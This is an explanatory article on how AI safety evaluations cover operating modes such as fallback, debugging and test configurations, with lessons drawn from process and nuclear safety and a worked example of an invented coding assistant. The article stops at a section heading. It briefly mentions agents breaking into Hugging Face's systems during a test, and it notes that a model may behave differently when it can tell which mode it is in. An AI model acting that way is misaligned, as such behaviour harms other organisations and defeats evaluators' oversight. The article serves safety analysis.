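# How AI safety evaluations cover operating modes outside the main deployment configuration

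## What operating modes are and what an evaluation covers

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually runs safety evaluations. Its staff give the system harmful requests, hard tasks and chances to misbehave, and judge the results against criteria set beforehand. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, distinguishes testing, which produces evidence under specified conditions, from evaluation, which uses that evidence to reach a judgement. Developers often publish the judgement in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its capabilities and risks.

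When a developer reports that a system passed its safety evaluations, the result strictly covers only the ways of running it whose conditions the tests reproduced, plus any others for which the developer can explain why the result carries over. It may not cover the system when it runs as a backup for another model, is used inside the developer's own offices, is under repair, or is being tested with its protections switched off. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in a test rather than in a product that customers use.

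### The terms

An operating mode is a way of running a system, with its own functions, permissions, safeguards and users. A car is in one mode on the road and another in a garage with a mechanic's laptop plugged into it. Engineers in older industries have counted accidents by mode, and they analyse start-up and maintenance separately from normal operation.

A configuration is narrower than an operating mode and means the exact settings in use: the model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the tools, permissions, safeguards, monitoring and network access. One mode can contain many configurations, since a company may rewrite its system prompt every week without users noticing any change in how the system works. The main deployment configuration is the one most users use. Most published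 evaluation results refer to it, although developers do not always run their tests in it.

A safeguard is a measure around or within the model that prevents or detects harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, which covers a model for programming work, distinguishes in its introduction between model-level measures, such as safety training, and product-level ones, such as limits on network access and a sandbox (an isolated space in which the model's commands run). This distinction matters for operating modes because a model run in another product keeps its safety training but not the original product's sandbox.

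The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and determines when to stop. An evaluation harness is different software that gives out the test tasks, records what happens and grades the outcome.

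A transition is a change from one mode to another, including any state the system carries over. If a backup model takes over halfway through a conversation, it inherits text that another model wrote, and perhaps that model's open files and permissions. A test that starts the backup model on an empty conversation gives no evidence about how it handles what it inherits.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions that the developer designed the system for and claims it is safe in. Makers of automated vehicles call this the operational design domain. The evaluation scope is the set of configurations and conditions that an evaluation gives evidence about. The two need not match, and a developer can claim a wide operating envelope based on an evaluation with a narrow scope.

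### What an operating mode is not

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an automated driving system that its makers intend only for freeways, in daytime and in good weather. A failure mode is a way the system can go wrong, such as mistaking a lorry for open sky, and it can occur in any operating mode. An unusual input, such as a kind of vehicle that was absent from the training data, can appear even within the intended conditions. Fog is a change of environment that takes the car outside those conditions, but the car's functions and permissions stay the same until something changes them.

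The operating mode changes when the car pulls over instead of continuing, or when a technician takes the wheel with the sensors disconnected. A change of environment, such as fog, can cause a change of mode if the system detects it. The National Academies point out that the detector may rely on machine learning, in which case it will also make errors. A car that fails to detect the fog keeps driving in its ordinary mode, under conditions that nobody claimed were safe.

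Testers can find unusual inputs by asking the ordinary chat product more varied questions, but to learn how the same model behaves with its permission checks off, they have to test it in that configuration.

### Evaluating a model and evaluating a system

A model evaluation sends text to the weights and grades the output. A system evaluation tests the weights together with the harness, tools and safeguards around them. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations largely test the model alone, using isolated prompts and responses without the deployment context or user interface. Model-only evaluation is barely possible for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together.

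A language model draws its reply *y* from a probability distribution P(*y* | *c*; *w*), where *w* stands for the weights and *c* for everything the model is given: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the latest request. A different prompt or set of tools changes *c*, so the same weights can behave differently. Tools also change what a reply does, since a line of code that would otherwise only be displayed becomes an action once a harness executes it. External safeguards act on the text going in or coming out and can stop a reply from reaching the user.

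Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, reports results for the same weights accessed in two ways. One is the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software calls the model, tested without a system prompt. The other is claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, tested with a near-final version of its system prompt. On single harmful requests in seven languages, 96.34% of responses were harmless through the API and 98.54% on claude.ai, so harmful responses were about two and a half times as frequent without the system prompt.

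In the child-safety tests, the model gave harmless responses to single requests 100% of the time, both through the API and on claude.ai. The two settings differed in longer conversations, where a simulated user steers gradually towards harm. In those, the model behaved appropriately in 86% of cases through the API and 99% on claude.ai.

Anthropic attributes the gap to the safety instructions in the system prompt. But the API figures pool runs with and without extended reasoning, while claude.ai offers Opus 5 only with reasoning on, and some of the gap may come from that difference. Whatever the cause, the claude.ai figure does not describe a product built on the API.

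*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output depends on the interface people use and on whether the model can search the web, so benchmarks run only through an API miss part of what users get.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the largest experiment on harnesses. It tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, once by direct API call and once inside each of three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the harnesses each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends the parts to separate calls of the model and merges the answers. Some models' scores changed much more than the average, and in opposite directions. On a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered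 Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions.

Some of the 7.3 points reflects measurement rather than the model's behavior. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model received an open question. Gringras found that this change of format can move a score by 5 to 20 points even without a harness, partly because graders score the two formats differently. Each configuration still needs its own test, because if a score shifts when the harness changes, for whatever reason, the bare model's score cannot substitute for the product's.

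Third, safeguards can differ while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those blocks relaxed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Neither configuration's tests can replace the other's, because testing Mythos gives evidence about what the model can do, while testing Fable gives evidence about what a member of the public can get out of it. Anthropic commits to stating in each section of the card which configuration it tested.

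Even so, a single statement about safeguards can mislead readers about what an evaluation covers. Anthropic writes in one place that Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and in another that it has none, which are two different configurations. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that its evaluations include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. Forty pages later, it specifies that the results on harmful requests exclude the real-time probes and monitoring it uses in production.

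In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that safety is a property of the whole deployment stack, not a single quantity attached to a model. They use "evaluation deception" to describe results that are valid in a narrow test setting but that people read as evidence of broader safety. Their article is a perspective piece and reports no new measurements, but the Opus 5 and map-reduce figures give its argument some support, at least for the kinds of behaviour those tests measure.

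### Five kinds of mode

Outside the main deployment configuration, AI systems run in five kinds of mode.

- Fallback mode is what the system does when its normal function is unavailable, or when the operator withholds it or no longer trusts it. At a busy hour, a chat service passes a student's question to an older model.
- Auxiliary mode is regular use of the same model through another interface or inside the developer's company. A travel agency's app sends its customers' questions to the model through the API.
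- Maintenance mode is the state of a system while staff update, repair, reconfigure or restart it, as when engineers load a new version onto half of the servers overnight.
- Debugging mode gives a developer or operator extra access, or fewer checks, in order to find faults. A support engineer reopens a customer's failed session with the full logs visible.
- Test mode serves to train or measure the system. A team sets the model hacking exercises with the blocking classifier (a second program that screens requests and replies) switched off, because, as Lu notes, testers sometimes need to see behaviour that a safeguard would suppress.

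Developers already vary their protections along some of these lines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes for models under research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale for public release.

The kinds of operating mode overlap. For example, an employee might open an unreleased model with its classifier off to find out why the model keeps deleting files. This is debugging, because she is looking for a fault with fewer checks than usual. If her colleagues use that model for their daily work, it is also auxiliary use, and if her notes feed into the decision to release it, she is also running a test. The useful facts for an evaluator are which weights and tools the configuration includes, which safeguards are off, and who is watching, so there is no use in arguing over the label.

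Commercial products also make operating modes harder to distinguish. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every enterprise customer, although Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to customers it has vetted. The product uses the restricted version's weights and relaxed safeguards, but its interface is much narrower.

### The rules

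Four sets of rules affect which modes a developer must examine. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general AI law and sets separate obligations for providers of general-purpose models. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and explains how those providers can meet their obligations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also requires such developers to keep safety protocols and report incidents.

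### An invented coding assistant

In an invented example, a company sells a coding assistant called Lathe, which reads a customer's code, proposes changes and runs commands. The main chat product accounts for 90% of its sessions and the programming interface for 7%. Another 2% run on an older fallback model that takes over when the main model is overloaded. The last 1% are debugging sessions, in which the company's engineers replay failures. The count excludes maintenance and test runs because they serve no customer's task.

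| Safeguard | Main chat product (90%) | Programming interface (7%) | Fallback model (2%) | Debugging (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes, from an older model | Yes |
| Company's system prompt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Blocking classifier | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sandbox without internet access | Yes | Customer decides | Yes | No |
| Human approval of each command | Yes | Customer decides | Yes | No |
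| Monitoring | Live | Daily review of logs | Live | Log only |

Suppose the company tests Lathe thoroughly in the main chat product and reports that it passed. That result directly covers 90% of sessions. The programming interface uses the same weights, but one safeguard is missing there and two depend on the customer. The fallback model has different weights, so even a finding about the main model's training can't be applied to it without further argument. If the company had run a standard benchmark on the bare model, with no system prompt or tools, the test would have resembled the 7% more closely than the 90%.

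A mode's share of sessions doesn't measure its risk. In a month with a million sessions, a 1% share is 10,000 sessions in which Lathe can reach the internet and run commands without approval. Only its training restrains it in those sessions, and a log shows afterwards what it did.

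## Why safety engineering analyses every mode

A chemical plant that runs around the clock spends most of the year in one steady state, much as Lathe spends most of its sessions in the main chat product. Operators only occasionally start, stop or repair the plant. Safety engineers analyse these operations separately because a study of the steady state tends to miss their specific hazards, and because they can be more dangerous per hour than normal running. Most of the evidence comes from chemical plants and nuclear reactors. It leaves little doubt that the hazards exist, but the figures people quote for their size are much less reliable.

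### What the rules require

The main US rule for plants that handle dangerous chemicals is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (standard 1910.119), issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It requires employers to carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a plant could leak, burn or explode. The analysis must cover "the hazards of the process". *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016) interprets that phrase as covering every mode, since nothing in the rule limits it to routine operation. Bridges is a consultant and Marshall works for OSHA, but their paper is not OSHA policy.

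The rule is more explicit about written instructions. It requires employers to write down the steps for each operating phase, including initial start-up, normal operations, temporary operations and emergency shutdown (reprinted in a US Department of Energy handbook, DOE 1996).

OSHA's appendix *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* recommends that the hazard analysis consider both "routine and nonroutine" human actions, and that the team include people who know the maintenance procedures. It also recommends that start-up instructions state where limits differ from normal running, for example how fast to heat a unit. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, quote the appendix as requiring analysis "during all modes of operation". OSHA's own wording in the part on hazard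 analysis is narrower, and the appendix creates no duties, so the legal duty to analyse every mode depends on how inspectors read a broad phrase.

Inspectors have read it broadly. In 1993, workers at an Ashland Oil refinery in Kentucky were relighting a heater after a two-week maintenance stop. They had bypassed safety shutdown features and did not check the firebox for gas. The heater exploded and killed one of them. As Bridges and Marshall recount, state inspectors cited the company because its hazard analysis covered only the unit's normal mode. Under the settlement, the company redid all its analyses to include mistakes in the steps of every non-continuous procedure.

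The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, explains in Regulatory Guide 1.174 how plant owners can use risk estimates to justify changes to the terms of their licence. Travers (2000), in *Proposed Staff Plan for Low Power and Shutdown Risk Analysis Research*, quotes the guide's requirement that the assessment address "all plant operating modes and initiating events". An initiating event is whatever first goes wrong in an accident. The guide doesn't require a full numerical study of each mode. A qualitative treatment may be enough for some modes, but owners can't leave any out.

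### Accidents per hour in chemical plants

People in the process industries often cite figures from Bridges and his co-authors. They report that 60% to 75% of major accidents in continuous processes from 1970 to 1989 happened in non-routine modes, mainly start-up and online maintenance. They also listed 47 major accidents from 1987 to 2010 and polled more than 50 clients, who put the share at 70%. They add that most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less.

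If a share *p* of accidents happens in modes that fill a share *f* of the time, the accident rate per hour in those modes, relative to the rate in normal operation, is

(*p* / *f*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)).

If 70% of accidents happen in 5% of the time, the accident rate during that time is about 44 times the rate during the rest (14 ÷ 0.316). The result is sensitive to both inputs, especially the share of time.

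| Share of major accidents in non-routine modes | Modes fill 5% of the year | Modes fill 1% of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 times | 149 times |
| 70% | 44 times | 231 times |
| 75% | 57 times | 297 times |

Bridges and his co-authors put the ratio at 30 to 50 times, which fits the 5% column. The 1% column only illustrates a plant that hardly ever stops.

The 5% covers only the time a plant is shut down, but the accidents include those during online maintenance, which workers carry out while the plant is running. The calculation should therefore include the hours spent on online maintenance too. If all non-routine work took up 20% of the year, 70% of the accidents would imply a rate about nine times the normal one, which is still a large difference but far less than 44 times.

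Bridges's firm, the Process Improvement Institute, carries out hazard analyses for clients, so Bridges also has an interest in the answer. The poll covered those same clients. The figures also differ between papers. In 2011 Bridges and Clark counted 66% of the 47 accidents as non-routine, while in 2016 Bridges and Marshall gave 69%, a difference of one or two accidents. This barely affects the conclusion, but it suggests that sorting an accident into a mode takes judgement.

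Other bodies support this practice. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated a 2008 accident at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia and asked the company to address all phases of operation in its hazard analyses. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' body, added a section on analysing non-routine procedures to its 2008 guidelines. Neither provides an independent count of accidents by mode. This evidence makes it plausible that non-routine modes are more dangerous, but a specific multiple such as 44 deserves little confidence.

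The explanation for the difference is more convincing than the estimate of its size. Protections that work in steady running are often bypassed or ineffective during start-up or repair. Operators have less practice at these tasks and must make more decisions themselves. Bridges and Clark estimate that workers have more than a 1 in 100 chance of making a mistake when following a procedure. They think fatigue, lack of practice and pressure to restart can raise that chance to 1 in 10 per task.

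### A requirement met on paper

Many plants use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team divides the equipment into sections and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow or pressure in each section were too high or too low. Some teams add "deviations during startup" or "deviations during maintenance" as further topics for each section, so the report mentions every mode.

Bridges and Clark argue that this catches only a fraction of the accidents specific to those modes, because the team is still thinking about a plant in continuous operation. Bridges and Marshall write in their abstract that the usual studies of continuous operation find about 5% to 10% of the accident scenarios for start-up, shutdown and online maintenance. They also write there that hazard analyses may be missing perhaps 70% of non-routine scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.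 Both figures are best read as practitioners' estimates.

Their example from BP's refinery in Texas City, where a unit exploded during start-up in 2005, is more persuasive than the percentages. A tall column in the unit had a switch that warned when the liquid inside rose too high. The hazard analysis team considered continuous operation and decided the switch was not critical, because instruments in neighbouring units would reveal a problem with the level and an operator would see it on the gauge during rounds twice a shift.

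None of that held during start-up. Operators routinely filled the bottom of the column above both the switch and the range of the level instrument. Readings in the neighbouring units fluctuate during a start-up, so a strange value there would not have alarmed anyone. Bridges and Clark think that a team working through the start-up procedure would probably have recognised the switch as critical, and might have had it moved higher and connected to cut off the feed. They wrote this after the accident, when the answer was easier to see. The team's reasons for dismissing the switch were sound for one mode but not for start-up, and adding the word "startup" to a form would not have exposed that.

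A company can also review the right procedure but check it for the wrong hazards. Many firms carry out a job safety analysis, which covers slips, burns and fumes. Opening a steam valve before a feed valve may pass that analysis, even though it could overheat the reactor and start a runaway reaction.

Contra Costa County in California tries to close this gap by having its auditors check whether a plant has analysed its procedures for steps that someone might miss or take out of order. A plant can't pass this check by listing the modes it considered. The next section describes this kind of analysis.

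### Reactors that are shut down

Nuclear engineers had an extra reason to neglect the quieter modes, because a plant seems safe once operators shut down the reactor and the chain reaction stops. But the fuel keeps producing decay heat, and pumps have to remove that heat for as long as the fuel stays in the reactor.

On 20 March 1990, the Vogtle plant in Georgia was 24 days into a refuelling outage. Its staff had lowered the cooling water to "mid-loop", a level that leaves so little water above the fuel that it can soon boil. One of the two emergency diesel generators was out of service for maintenance. Then a truck driver backed into a pole supporting the line that brought in outside power. The other diesel started, ran for 80 seconds and stopped. Operators restarted it, and it stopped again. Thirty-six minutes into the event, they used the manual emergency start, and it kept running. By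 then the water had warmed from 90°F to 136°F (32°C to 58°C).

The event led the NRC to study shutdown as a whole. In *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993), NRC staff concluded that the public had been adequately protected, but that many significant events had occurred and substantial improvements were possible. They traced the weaknesses mainly to "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe.'" Even the fire-protection rules did not apply to a reactor that was shut down, although maintenance work can make a fire more likely.

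The risk studies of the time had the same gap. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace the equipment failures and human errors that could follow, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that damage the reactor core. Travers reports that by 2000 every US plant had such an assessment for full power, while few had one for low power or shutdown.

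The NRC commissioned detailed studies of two plants, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Surry in Virginia. Chu and Pratt present the Surry results in *Risk Contribution from Low Power and Shutdown of a Pressurized Water Reactor*, and Travers summarises both studies.

| | Grand Gulf, cold shutdown | Surry, mid-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year in this state | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Core damage per million years, from this state | 2 | 5 |
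| Core damage per million years, from full power | 4 | 40 |
| Rate per hour in this state, relative to full power | about 14 times | about 1.9 times |

These figures leave out fires, floods and earthquakes. Over a whole year, core damage at Surry was about one-eighth as frequent at mid-loop as at full power because the plant spends so little time at mid-loop, but hour for hour it was nearly twice as likely at mid-loop. Regulators need the yearly figure to assess the plant's total risk. The hourly figure is the one a manager needs when deciding whether to prolong the outage by a day.

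An accident at mid-loop would also be more likely to release radioactive material outside the plant, because the containment building is often open during the work. Chu and Pratt therefore found that long-term harm to the public from mid-loop operation was comparable to that from full power, even though core damage was less likely. Early deaths were far less likely, because the most dangerous short-lived substances would already have decayed.

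Fire was a particular problem at Surry during mid-loop operation, because a single fire in any of a few critical places could destroy almost all the equipment needed to deal with an accident. There were fewer such places at full power. Two sets of emergency cables that seem independent in one mode can be a single point of failure in another.

Travers cites foreign studies that put the core-damage risk from shutdown at anywhere from 25% to 225% of the risk from full power. In a US study of the Brunswick plant, loss of cooling was more dangerous when it began at full power than when it began in cold shutdown. These results do not support a general rule that shutdown is worse, and they show that nobody could have known which mode was worse at a given plant without analysing it.

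A rate per hour also hides changes within a mode. At Surry, the average rate from 13 to 75 hours after shutdown was about 20 times the rate after 768 hours, because decay heat falls over time and operators have longer to react. Travers warns that multiplying Grand Gulf's hourly rate up to a full year in cold shutdown would overstate the risk for similar reasons, and also because equipment comes back from maintenance over time.

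Moving between modes carries its own risk. Studies of four plants with faults in the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators found that, for a 24-hour repair, shutting down carried between 4 and 300 times the risk of continuing to run. Engineers who applied another method to a different system at two plants found the two choices roughly equal in risk. Moving to a supposedly safe state therefore needs analysis like any other operation, and the same applies when a company treats a fallback model as the cautious option.

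The draft report *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025) estimates the core-damage frequency from shutdown for one reactor at a two-reactor plant. The estimate is 13 per million years for the plant as it was in 2012, and about half that with backup equipment added later. The largest contributions come from two states in which the cavity above the reactor is flooded with water. Accidents develop slowly in these states, but the plant stays in them for a long time, and much of its safety equipment is out of service for maintenance.

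### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several of these causes have close counterparts in AI systems, most plainly the missing protection. In Lathe's debugging sessions, only training still restrains the model. An evaluation of the main product may hide a weakness in that training, because the classifier catches whatever the training fails to prevent. Similarly, the Texas City switch seemed dispensable as long as other instruments could detect the problem.

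Changes can also combine. At the Cooper nuclear plant in 1998, workers were maintaining a room cooler while most of an opening for air circulation was covered. Operators did not realise that the two together had disabled a set of cooling pumps. At Lathe's maker, one team might switch off the classifier to investigate false alarms on the same afternoon that another team gives the sandbox internet access to download a software package. Each team could have a good reason and approval for its own change without either having approved the combination.

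People at AI companies also get little practice at rare procedures. An engineer who moves customers to a backup model twice a year will know that task less well than a colleague knows the daily job of watching the ordinary service. More human intervention adds errors, but it can also help people notice problems. Chu and Pratt note that workers are likely to spot a fire sooner during shutdown because more of them are walking around the plant. Similarly, an engineer who follows a debugging session command by command may catch something that automated monitoring would miss. Whether human involvement helps depends on what people can see and whether they have time to act.

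The physical reasons for analysing every mode do not apply to AI models. A reactor holds heat that operators can't switch off, and a chemical plant has to pass through unstable temperatures and pressures before it runs steadily. A model that has stopped running does nothing, although code it wrote earlier may continue to run elsewhere. The danger with AI comes from running the model with unusual access, so how much attention a mode deserves depends on what the model can reach and what would stop it. Unlike decay heat, which falls from day to day, this danger does not fade by itself, and a debugging session with open internet access is as risky in its third week as in its first hour.

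A language model's input may also reveal which mode it is in, information that reactor equipment doesn't have, and the model may act differently because of it. This makes it harder to apply a result from one mode to another for a model than for a pump.

An AI developer can copy a configuration and run it thousands of times in isolation, which nobody can do with a refinery start-up. This advantage shrinks as the number of configurations grows. An AI company may change its prompts, tools and weights every few weeks, whereas a reactor passes through a modest number of defined states during an outage.

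The largest difference is in the data. For its study of shutdown, the NRC started from a database of 348 events, most from a two-and-a-half-year period. Its analysts also had decades of records on how often pumps, valves and operators fail. There are no comparable records of how many hours or sessions AI systems spend in each mode and how many serious incidents occur there. Without both counts, nobody can calculate a ratio for AI systems like those in the tables above, and the figure of 44 from chemical plants can't be used to estimate it.

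A developer could start collecting the counts for its own product. Suppose Lathe's maker recorded 20 serious incidents in a year, 4 of them in debugging sessions, which make up 1% of all sessions. The rate per session in debugging would be about 25 times the rate in other sessions. With only 4 incidents, that estimate would be very rough, and one debugging incident more or fewer would move it to about 31 or 19. The company would still learn that a fifth of its serious incidents came from a mode its published evaluation did not cover.

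## How operating modes are identified

Lathe is an example with four stated modes, but a company has to find out how many modes a real system has. The designers will remember the modes they planned, but may not remember one that a colleague created during a repair. Safety engineers therefore check the design, the written procedures, the list of people who can give the system commands, and the records of what the system did.

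### Drawing states and transitions

The usual starting point is a state diagram, with a box for each mode and an arrow for each transition from one mode to another. With *n* modes there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows, because A to B and B to A count separately. Lathe's four modes have 12 possible arrows, and adding a maintenance mode and a test mode would raise that to 30.

The analyst writes down what would trigger each transition, including those nobody intends.

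| From | To main chat | To programming interface | To fallback | To debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main chat | – | Customer passes the session to their own software | Main model is overloaded | Engineer replays a failed session |
| Programming interface | Customer opens the job in the chat product | – | Main model is overloaded | Engineer replays a failed job |
| Fallback | Load falls | Load falls | – | Engineer replays a failed session |
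| Debugging | Should never happen | Should never happen | Should never happen | – |

Some problems appear only when a job moves between modes. A job that moves from the programming interface to the fallback model loses the blocking classifier, and a person must then approve each command. If the job is a customer's overnight script, nobody is there to approve commands, so it stalls unless the customer has built a way around the approval. The software that routes jobs must also record where each one came from, or it may return a job to the wrong configuration when the load falls.

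The three forbidden transitions are worth testing too. For example, a tester can try to hand a repaired session back to a customer while the approval checks are still off.

### Inside and outside the intended context

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) combines a state diagram, which shows how a system can run, with the developer's claims about where the system is safe. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, at the University of York, write mainly about physical machines such as cars, ships and delivery robots. Their guidance explains how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment.

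The top claim in a SACE safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The developer supports this claim with one argument for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it.

The developer defines the context by stating which tasks the system performs by itself, the conditions in which it performs them, and the sequences of events it may encounter there. The description has to be detailed enough for the system. For example, a description of an office that lists "walls" is too coarse for a delivery robot, because some sensors can't detect a translucent wall.

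Operation outside the intended conditions needs a separate argument because, according to *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), it is unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay within those conditions. The developer has to show that the system recognises when it is leaving them, follows a strategy to keep the risk low while outside, and crosses the boundary safely in both directions.

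Hawkins and colleagues classify a system's possible states by whether it is operating autonomously and whether it is inside the defined conditions. This separates changes of mode from changes of environment, such as the fog in the earlier driving example. There are 12 possible transitions between the four resulting states. The guidance marks two of them "should never happen", and in both the system starts operating autonomously while outside its conditions. The accompanying diagram shows only eight transitions and omits one of the two forbidden ones. Checking all *n*(*n* − 1) transitions between *n* states in a table catches any that a diagram omits.

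The guidance also covers errors at the boundary. A system may detect the boundary too late, detect one that isn't there, or switch rapidly back and forth. Lathe could switch back and forth if the load hovers around the threshold for using the fallback model, so that one job alternates between two models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside its conditions for a minimum period after each crossing.

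Identifying the operating mode is easier for AI developers in one respect, because software can read its own settings exactly, while a farm robot may be unable to tell when sleet has become snow. SACE is less useful for maintenance because it covers only safety work done before deployment and leaves work done during operation and maintenance to other processes.

### Two questions for every step

Mistakes can also create modes that no one designed. To find them, a team can go through each written procedure step by step and ask what happens if someone doesn't perform the step or performs it wrong. Bridges and Clark define the two guide words for this study, "not performed" and "performed wrong". The first includes doing only part of a step, and the second includes doing too much or too little, using the wrong device, or reversing the order. For the most hazardous procedures, they recommend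 using seven or eight guide words to separate these errors.

Their worked example is a refinery procedure for a loss of cooling water. In one step, operators close the control valves to stop the feed to two reactors. If they miss a reactor, material keeps flowing into it without cooling, and the reaction may run away. The team lists what might reveal the mistake, such as temperature and pressure alarms, and notes that the flow meter is probably not sensitive enough to show a small leak through a bypass valve.

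The question about performing the step wrong revealed that the document listed closing the valves before stopping the pump, which was the wrong order. Following it could damage the pump's seal and cause a fire. In practice, operators usually stopped the pump first, and the team recommended changing the document to match.

The work is slow but manageable. After a fatal accident in 1989, Phillips rebuilt its polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, and a team analysed about 700 steps with the longer set of guide words. The team met for 40 hours a week for two and a half weeks, spending about nine minutes on each step. Bridges and Clark estimate that the two-guideword version would have taken less than two weeks. They also write that any procedure, "even a computer program", can be analysed this way if the written version is reasonably accurate.

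Applied to a short debugging procedure at Lathe's maker, the two questions give these answers:

| Step | Not performed | Performed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the failed session into a separate workspace | Lathe repeats its commands on the customer's live files | The copy includes the customer's passwords |
| Switch off command approval for this session | The engineer approves each command by hand | The engineer switches off approval for every session |
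| Replay the session | The fault stays unexplained | The engineer uses a newer model, and the fault doesn't appear |
| End the session and restore the settings | Lathe keeps running with nobody watching | The engineer restores the settings of a different session |

Two of these mistakes produce modes missing from the state diagram: the main chat product without command approval, and a debugging session that continues after the engineer has left. The published evaluation would not cover either mode, though each could last for days.

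### Mapping who can give commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, starts from everyone and everything that can give the system a command. This includes anyone who can change the system without following a procedure, whom a study of procedures misses. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component has broken.

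Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows each controller (a person, a team or a program), the commands it can give, and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why a controller might make these mistakes, for example because a warning arrives late.

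The map of controllers is especially useful for finding modes, since anyone who can change Lathe's settings can create one. Besides customers, this includes the customers' own software, the program that routes jobs, the engineers who debug failures, the staff who install new versions, and the testers. Suppose an engineer can open network access for a debugging session. The four questions give:

- If she leaves access closed, she may be unable to reproduce a fault that involves a download. This costs time but is not dangerous.
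- If she opens it while the copied session still contains a customer's passwords, Lathe could send them out.
- If she opens it before she starts the monitoring, nobody sees the first commands.
- If she leaves it open after she has finished, the next session inherits the access.

Researchers have applied STPA to advanced AI, but often only to part of a system's life. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic method of finding hazards. Its example covers a deployed AI agent and leaves out the work done before deployment. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also covers only the operating phase, and only one simple control arrangement. These limits keep the examples short, but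 they exclude many of the maintainers and testers whose access creates unusual modes.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a typical AI developer that runs a coding agent internally. The agent works in three contexts: ordinary coding tasks, autonomous runs that last from hours to a day, and a research setup in which parallel agents share findings. Each context amounts to an operating mode with its own safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks risky actions during the autonomous runs.

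Carlucci and colleagues used a related method that looks for gaps in published plans. They listed 21 control relationships and found four commands with no named controller. One is the command to pause, restrict or reroute a model, which includes falling back to a weaker, trusted model. The public documents do name an officer who can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit, so an outsider can learn who may expand a model's use but not who may restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have someone who can restrict use without saying so.

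Even their STPA diagram has only three controllers (a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent), with no separate place for maintainers or testers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes an on-call engineer in its analysis of an AI tool for safety analysis. It identifies hazards such as an unlogged model call and two documents that come from different model versions without anyone noticing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) divides its control structure into development and operations, which leaves room for people who work on a system before its users see it.

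*From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that STPA should be adapted for AI because people disagree about what counts as harm from an AI system, whereas everyone agrees that a plane shouldn't crash. Carlucci and colleagues applied the standard steps with little change. This doesn't conflict with the paper's argument, because they chose losses that a developer would readily recognise, such as losing control of its own code. They also accept that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents, so one team's control structure is weak evidence that the list of modes is complete.

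### Comparing the design with the records

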